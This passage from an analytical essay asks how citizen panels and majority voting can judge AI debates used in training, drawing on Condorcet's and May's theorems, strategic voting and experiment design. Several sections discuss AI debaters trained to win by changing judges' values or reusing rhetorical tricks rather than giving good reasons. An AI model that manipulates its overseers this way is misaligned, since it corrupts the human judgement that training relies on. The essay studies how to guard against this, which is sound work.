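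Adding up welfare is itself a moral choice. Someone who thinks patients have a right to the truth would not accept that enough mild opposing preferences could outweigh that right.

### Mixed motives

Some judges may vote on their own values while others on the same panel vote on what they think is best for everyone. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff described this problem in *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem* (1994). In his example, as reported in Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024), option A is in the interests of 40 per cent of voters and option B is in the interests of the other 60 per cent. Four in five voters in each group believe that B is for the common good. Those who would gain from A vote for their own interests, while those who would gain from B vote for what they believe is the common good.

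| What people vote on | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes on their own interests | 40% | 60% |
| Everyone votes on the common good | 20% | 80% |
| A's beneficiaries vote on interests, B's on the common good | 52% | 48% |

A wins because it gets the votes of the 40 per cent who benefit from it and a fifth of the other 60 per cent. Yet it benefits only a minority, and only a fifth of voters think it best for everyone. A panel of 101 drawn from these voters would choose A about 66 per cent of the time, and a panel of 1,001 about 90 per cent. Enlarging the panel makes the verdict more predictable, but the verdict still doesn't reflect the majority's interests or its view of the common good.

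The result holds only if morally motivated voters can make mistakes. If they never did, B's beneficiaries would vote as a bloc and the option for the common good would always win.

The problem also depends on voters' motives closely following their interests, which may be rare in elections. In the example, if 7 per cent of A's beneficiaries voted on the common good instead of their own interests, A would narrowly lose. If half of each group voted on the common good and half on their own interests, A would get only 30 per cent.

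A skilled debater might create the pattern deliberately. The debater for "sometimes" could tell judges to vote for it if they would want such comfort themselves, and otherwise to think of the patients who would. Judges who want the comfort would then vote on their own wishes, and the others on what they think is good for patients in general. In Wolff's example, B wins if everyone answers the same question, whichever of the two it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it an open question whether a group finds the collectively correct answer more easily when its members vote on their own good or on everyone's.

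### Majority rule as a fair procedure

Some justifications of majority rule do not depend on a correct answer. In *Defining Democratic Decision Making*, Arrhenius discusses a definition by the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö. Roughly, a group's choice is democratic if the option that most voters prefer wins, and the other option would have won if most voters had preferred it. By this standard, the panel's choice of "sometimes" is democratic whether or not the judges are right.

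The best-known argument of this kind is a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952. As List, in *Democracy, deliberation, and voting*, explains, May's theorem supports majority rule by its procedural properties, whereas Condorcet's supports it by the reliability of its decisions. For two options, May proved that majority rule is the only rule that always gives a result (possibly a tie) and satisfies three conditions:

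- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference who casts which vote.
- **Neutrality.** The rule treats both options alike.
- **Positive responsiveness.** If the options are tied and one voter moves towards one of them, that option wins. If an option is already winning, such a move never makes it lose.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side matters. If the numbers are equal, the result must be a tie, because swapping the two options would leave the numbers unchanged but reverse any winner. Positive responsiveness means that changing one vote then breaks the tie, and further votes for the leading side cannot undo its win. The option with more votes therefore always wins.

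Any other rule for a panel violates at least one of the conditions. Giving confident judges more weight violates anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds majority before an AI system may deceive anyone violates neutrality, because it favours honesty. Declaring no winner unless one side has two thirds of the votes violates positive responsiveness, since a 6–5 vote and a 7–4 vote would both count as ties. People may have good reasons for using one of these rules, but they have to argue for it.

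When a verdict trains an AI system, the 45 outvoted judges have a reason to accept it, since their votes counted as much as anyone else's. That is a good reason if the panel is choosing a rule for its own members, but in AI training it decides for many people who did not vote, including the patients who will talk to the system. Selection by lot gives every citizen an equal chance of serving, so no citizen is left out for being thought incompetent. It does not help people in other countries who use the same system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view that people excluded from a decision are owed reasons for being ruled by those who excluded them.

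The judges also vote on one question, but training affects a system's behaviour on others. A debater that wins the hospital debate by describing the woman's grief may learn to appeal to grief in a debate about medication that nobody voted on. If developers train a model to predict verdicts, as Irving and colleagues suggested, the model will decide thousands of debates that no citizen judged.

The panelists' equal say also supports only the claim that the panel chose "sometimes", not the claim that "sometimes" is the better answer. Training treats a rewarded answer as the better one, and under majority rule a 51–50 vote produces the same reward as a unanimous one. A developer could reasonably use the verdict to set a policy for the hospital's system, much as a legislature sets a rule that it may later repeal. That use assumes less than training the system to tell people that such deception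 is right.

### Values before and after the debate

The judges' values may change while they read. Suppose 55 per cent of citizens would vote for "never" before reading the debate. Reading it moves 16 in every hundred citizens to "sometimes" and 6 the other way, so 55 per cent would then vote for "sometimes". A panel of 101 would choose "never" 84 per cent of the time if it voted before reading, and "sometimes" 84 per cent of the time if it voted afterwards. Both votes are equally good samples, but of citizens' values at different times.

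On factual questions, researchers can tell which vote is better. Rahman and colleagues could classify every change of mind about COVID-19 as a move towards or away from the truth. Carro and colleagues told their AI judges to start from a previously stated belief and revise it only if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and an answer key showed whether the revisions were improvements. No such key exists for the question of deceiving patients, on which 22% of citizens changed their minds. How readily people's values change is also uncertain. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found that prior beliefs mattered a great deal on subjective questions, but its judges were AI models.

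The case for counting the later vote is that people should decide after hearing the arguments. Many citizens have never thought about whether a machine may lie to a patient, so their first answer may be little more than a guess. Some will change their vote only because they learned a fact, for example that hearing of the death again makes the woman grieve as if for the first time. Their later vote expresses the same values better. Others may come to think their old values were mistaken, as people have done about slavery, and would not want to be held to them.

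The case for using judges' earlier values is that an AI system trained to win should not choose the standard by which it wins. If debaters are rewarded according to the values judges hold after the debate, changing those values helps them as much as giving good reasons. The standard of correctness would also depend on the debate, which it must not do. And the verdict would no longer represent the public, because most citizens have not read the transcript and still hold their earlier values.

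This problem affects every reading of the verdict. The verdict can still be an accurate sample of opinion after the debate, but an organiser who reports it as what citizens think is mistaken, because most citizens have not heard the debate. Miller's "true" interest is what a voter would prefer with complete information, but there may be no single such preference if the order or framing of the information changes what people value. May's theorem applies however the judges came to cast their votes, so it ensures that no judge has more influence than another but does not prevent a debater from having more influence than any of them.

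A small shift in votes would be enough to reverse a narrow majority. If a rhetorical trick moved people's votes on values by 8.6 percentage points, the amount Liu and colleagues found for judges of detective stories, a 55 per cent majority would become a 46 per cent minority. The chance that a panel of 101 sided with the original majority would fall from 84 to 23 per cent.

One compromise is to let the debate change judges' beliefs about facts but not the values they vote on. Judges would state their values beforehand, and afterwards vote for the answer that best served those values, given what they had learned. Debaters would then gain nothing by changing judges' values. But people may not notice when their values have changed, and others could not easily check whether a judge had applied the old ones. The rule would also stop judges who had changed their values for good reasons from voting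 on their new ones.

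## How could a panel be set up to come closer to the conditions?

The theorem requires a question to have a correct answer, and the way a panel is set up can't change whether it has one. The organiser has more influence over the other two conditions, independence and competence, and can change what the judges read, the order in which they read it and how their votes are counted. The organiser can then use questions with known answers to test whether the changes helped.

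### Several debates on one question

Selection by lot cannot stop a transcript from misleading everyone who reads it, but the organiser can give different judges different transcripts. In the 70/30 example, a panel of 101 reading one debate is right about 70 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that the two AI systems debate the question 15 times from scratch, and that a separate jury of seven reads each debate. A jury of seven is right 80 per cent of the time after a truth-conducive debate and 20 per cent after a misleading one, so its verdict is right with probability

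$$0.7 \times 0.80 + 0.3 \times 0.20 = 0.62$$

If whether one debate is misleading is unrelated to whether the others are, the 15 verdicts are independent, and Condorcet's formula applies with juries in place of voters. The majority of the juries is then right about 83 per cent of the time. The table compares this with other ways of using the same 105 judges.

| Arrangement | Right |
|---|---|
| One debate, 105 judges | 70% |
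| 15 debates, 7 judges each, majority of the juries | 83% |
| 15 debates, 7 judges each, majority of all 105 votes | 85% |
| 105 debates, one judge each | 89% |

Giving each judge a separate debate works best here, and it may cost little more, since AI systems write debates cheaply and people read them slowly. But with one judge per debate, the organiser cannot tell whether a wrong verdict came from a misleading debate or a careless judge. Assigning a jury of seven to each debate lowers accuracy by a few points but provides some evidence about which debates mislead.

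The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which several doctors each run their own test on one patient. It notes that the doctors' errors may still not be independent, because something about the patient's body could interfere with every test.

In an AI debate, the question or the debating model could have the same effect. If 30 per cent of questions mislead judges in every debate, because the truth is hard to believe or the model lacks the decisive fact, all 15 juries tend to err together and their majority is right 70 per cent of the time, as before. If half of the misleading debates come from such questions and the rest from unlucky transcripts, the majority is right about 80 per cent of the time. On any question where each jury is more likely to be wrong than right, adding debates makes a wrong majority verdict more likely.

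Fresh debates between copies of one model may also differ less than the organiser hopes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, asked 28 language models to approve or reject claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. When they sampled the same model repeatedly, its errors were almost identical each time, and a majority vote of three samples was hardly better than a single sample. They sampled verdicts rather than debates, and a long debate has more room to vary. But a debater might still find the same misleading argument every time, and one trained to win might use the same rhetorical trick in every transcript.

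The organiser could use debaters from different developers, but Kohli's results on AI judges suggest that this alone may not help much. Mixing strong and weak models can make their errors more independent, but it also lowers the average competence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), combining six leading AI judges with five weaker ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the majority of all 11 was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for three of the leading models alone.

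If the organiser uses the verdicts to train the debaters, they also have to choose which verdict sets the reward. In the example, if each debate is rewarded by its own jury's verdict, the right side wins the reward 62 per cent of the time. Rewarding all 15 debates by the overall majority raises this to 83 per cent, but a debater may then be rewarded for a speech that persuaded nobody.

### Speaking order and instructions

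If speaking order favours one side, the organiser can vary the order between judges so that it does not bias the whole panel the same way. Liu and colleagues, for example, found accuracy of 63 per cent when the truthful debater spoke first and 41 per cent when that debater spoke second. The gap may partly reflect the difficulty of their four stories, on which accuracy ranged from 29 to 72 per cent.

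Suppose order explains the whole gap between 63 and 41 per cent. If the organiser tosses one coin to set the order for all 101 judges, the panel is almost always right after one result and right about 3 per cent of the time after the other, so on average it is right 51 per cent of the time. If the organiser tosses a separate coin for each judge, every vote has the same chance of being right, (0.63 + 0.41)/2 = 0.52, and no vote depends on the order other judges saw. The panel is then right 66 per cent of the time.

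Flipping a separate coin for each judge leaves the judge's average competence unchanged, so it helps only if that average is above one half. If judges were right 55 per cent of the time under one order and 41 per cent under the other, the average would be 48 per cent. A panel with one shared order would then be right about 44 per cent of the time, and a panel with separate orders only 34 per cent.

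An organiser can show the same debate to half the judges in one order and half in the other only if the transcript makes sense both ways. Carro and colleagues' debaters wrote their speeches simultaneously, so either speech could be shown first. If the second debater replies to the first, the organiser needs to run two debates, one with each debater going first, and show each debate to half the judges.

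Better instructions could raise judges' competence. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they vote. Among their participants who explained their choice, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. The gap was wider in a story about a stolen necklace, where heel marks in a carpet pointed to the thief, at 85 against 25 per cent. But in a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did worse than the others, at 63 against 76 per cent.

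Liu and colleagues also mention that checklists have made the decisions of different courtroom judges more alike. This could be a drawback on a panel, because a checklist that every judge follows is a new common cause of their votes. If it directs them to the wrong kind of evidence, they will all make the same mistake.

### The voting rule

If a panel of 11 voted aloud instead of by secret ballot, and everyone copied the first speaker, the panel would be only as reliable as that one judge. If each judge were right 65 per cent of the time, the panel would be too, while a majority of 11 independent judges would be right 85 per cent of the time.

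Anonymity may also make judges less careful, since members of large, anonymous bodies may feel less responsible and put in less effort, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If judges are right 60 per cent of the time on a panel of 11 but only 52 per cent on a panel of 101, the smaller panel's majority is right 75 per cent of the time and the larger panel's 66 per cent. Liu and colleagues paid their judges a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer, but an organiser can do this only when the answer is known.

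Another option is to announce no verdict when the vote is close. In the 70/30 example, a panel of 11 that always decides by simple majority is right 64 per cent of the time. If it needs at least eight votes on one side, it reaches a verdict in only 44 per cent of debates and is right in 69 per cent of those. Abstaining removes many of the errors from individual judges' luck, but accuracy on a single debate still can't exceed 70 per cent.

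Stricter thresholds are more useful when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Suppose a panel decides whether to approve an AI system's answer, good and bad answers are equally common, and approving a bad one does four times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Approval is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 80 per cent likely to be good. With seven independent judges whose competence is always 0.65, an answer is 65 per cent likely to be good after a 4–3 vote for approval and 86 per cent likely after a 5–2 vote, so the organiser should require five votes.

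In the 70/30 example, no vote on a single debate would meet the standard because of the ceiling, but fifteen juries, each reading a different debate, could meet it. If the debates mislead independently of one another, a 9–6 split among the juries makes a good answer about 81 per cent likely.

Li and Hai tested thresholds of this kind on committees of three to nine AI models. They estimated each model's error rates and the models' shared errors on half of the items, chose a threshold for each committee, and measured the losses on the other half. Their loss adds the share of good items rejected to the share of bad items accepted, after weighting the second by its relative seriousness and frequency.

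| Rule | Average loss (multiplied by 100) |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Best threshold if errors were independent | 52.50 |
| Best threshold given the shared errors | 50.77 |

Most of the improvement came from taking the costs into account. Allowing for shared errors changed the chosen threshold in about 41 per cent of cases but lowered the loss by only another 1.73 points. Li and Hai also prove that, in their model of shared errors, no rule that uses only the votes can eliminate the loss, however large the committee. When errors are more strongly shared on bad items than on good ones, an overwhelming vote to approve can be a reason to reject.

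A simple majority may be good enough for many panels. Hossain and colleagues built a program that used 100 labelled examples from each new collection of tasks to choose between majority voting, a three-quarters threshold and two more elaborate rules. It chose the simple majority for all eight collections of factual claims they tried. Their voters were AI models, and the tasks all had known answers.

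### Why a judge might vote against their own judgment

Voting thresholds affect whether panelists vote honestly, as well as how accurate the panel is. In 1996 David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that jurors who all want the correct verdict may still have reason to vote against what they believe. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a vote changes the result only if the others are evenly split, and that split is evidence about the answer.

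In one example, three judges decide by majority whether a claim is true. True and false claims are equally common. A true claim convinces each judge 90 per cent of the time, and a false one convinces each judge 40 per cent of the time. A judge who finds the claim convincing should think it 69 per cent likely to be true. But this judge's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which happens with 18 per cent of true claims and 48 per cent of false ones. In those cases, a claim that convinces this judge is 54 per cent likely to be false, so the judge does better to vote "false".

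If all three judges reason like this, they always vote "false", and their votes carry no information. The reasoning also fails, because it depends on the others voting sincerely. The organiser can remove the conflict by passing a claim only when all three judges vote for it. A judge's vote then matters only when the other two are convinced, so a convinced judge should vote "true" and an unconvinced one "false". In the example, this rule is also more accurate than majority voting, at 83 per cent against 81.

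The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three reasons to doubt that people vote strategically. They may be unable or unwilling to make the calculation, discussion before the vote can make strategic voting less likely, and they may value voting sincerely for its own sake. In a large panel, a single vote is so unlikely to decide the result that even a slight wish to be honest outweighs the strategic reason. An organiser can further reduce the incentive to vote strategically by asking judges only which debater they think is right and applying the threshold afterwards.

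### Testing the conditions on questions with known answers

An organiser cannot choose between these measures without knowing how competent the judges are and how their errors are related. Both can come from debates on questions whose answers are already known. Suppose *J* judges read each of *D* debates, and $k_d$ of them are right about debate *d*. The probability that two judges of the same debate are both right is then approximately

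$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{k_d(k_d-1)}{J(J-1)}$$

Each fraction is the share of pairs of judges in which both were right. Together with the average competence, it gives the correlation of errors. Two judges per debate are enough to calculate this correlation, and Kohli's estimates of the effective number of votes stabilized after about 200 questions. Finding out how often competence falls below one half requires more judges per debate.

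A feasible experiment could have the following design:

1. Specialists check the answers to 100 factual questions, each with two equally specific options.
2. Two AI systems debate every question twice, from scratch, and write their speeches simultaneously. This produces 200 transcripts.
3. The organiser recruits 600 people. Each judges five debates on five different questions, so 15 people read every transcript.
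4. A random draw for each judge and each debate decides which speech comes first.
5. Judges vote privately and state how confident they are.

The experiment would need fewer than twice the 369 people in Liu and colleagues' study. The researchers paid $4.50 for a session of about 15 minutes. At that rate, 3,000 judgments would cost about $13,500 before bonuses and platform fees.

If these debates matched the 70/30 example, the experiment would measure average competence to within about three percentage points and the effect of order to within about four. Each transcript would appear in both orders, so a difference in difficulty between questions could not be mistaken for an order effect, as it could in the detective stories.

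The organiser can use the second debate on each question to check whether using several debates would help, by calculating the correlation between judges who read different debates on the same question. In the example, this correlation would be about 0.08 if the questions themselves caused the misleading debates, and zero if the individual transcripts did. With 100 questions, the estimate would usually fall within 0.03 of the true value, which is close enough to tell these two causes apart.

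Counting wrong majorities would reveal little about misleading debates. With 15 judges per debate, about 69 of the 200 majorities would be wrong in the 70/30 example, compared with about 64 if judges' competence were 0.56 in every debate. The extreme results are more informative. In the 70/30 example, more than 20 debates would have at most four correct judges, compared with about four debates if competence never varied. The organiser could read those transcripts and look for a shared trick or subject.

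The analysis has to count each question, not each vote, as one observation. In one of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference between two sets of answers was significant in 79 per cent of samples when the test counted every vote separately, but in 52 per cent when it counted each question once. They also found that when only some of the judges share a weakness, the average correlation between judges can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable. An experiment with people should therefore record their backgrounds and check whether any group does much worse than the rest.

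### Why the estimates may not carry over

Competence can vary greatly even between collections of tasks with answer keys. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on two sets of paired answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. On average, the models chose the marked answer 92 per cent of the time in a general collection and 71 per cent in one about safety. The correlation between their errors was similar, at 0.56 and 0.60. The majority vote was slightly more accurate than the average model on the first collection and slightly less accurate on the second. An organiser who had measured competence only on the first would have greatly overestimated the panel's accuracy on the second.

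A lay panel faces a larger gap between test and use. Developers want AI debate for questions that people cannot easily check, so the test questions will tend to be easier than the real ones. Training also changes the debaters, so the organiser has to repeat the test with each new version, using questions the debaters have not seen.

For questions of value the difficulty is more basic, since competence and the correlation of errors both depend on having an answer key. An organiser might build one from moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees, but a good score on those would be little evidence of competence on contested questions like the hospital debate. As in Kohli's human data, a key based on majority opinion also cannot reveal an error that most people share.

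If a question involves both facts and values and the judges vote on each part separately, their record on similar factual claims is relevant to their vote on the facts, but not to their vote on the values.

Without an answer key, the organiser can still compare juries that read separate debates on the same question. Suppose nine of 15 juries decide that an AI system should sometimes deceive a patient and six decide that it never should. If the question has a correct answer, at most nine of the juries, or 60 per cent, were right. Disagreement between juries therefore sets an upper limit on how reliable they were. Even if all 15 had agreed, they could all have been wrong, because juries from the same population can make the same moral mistake.
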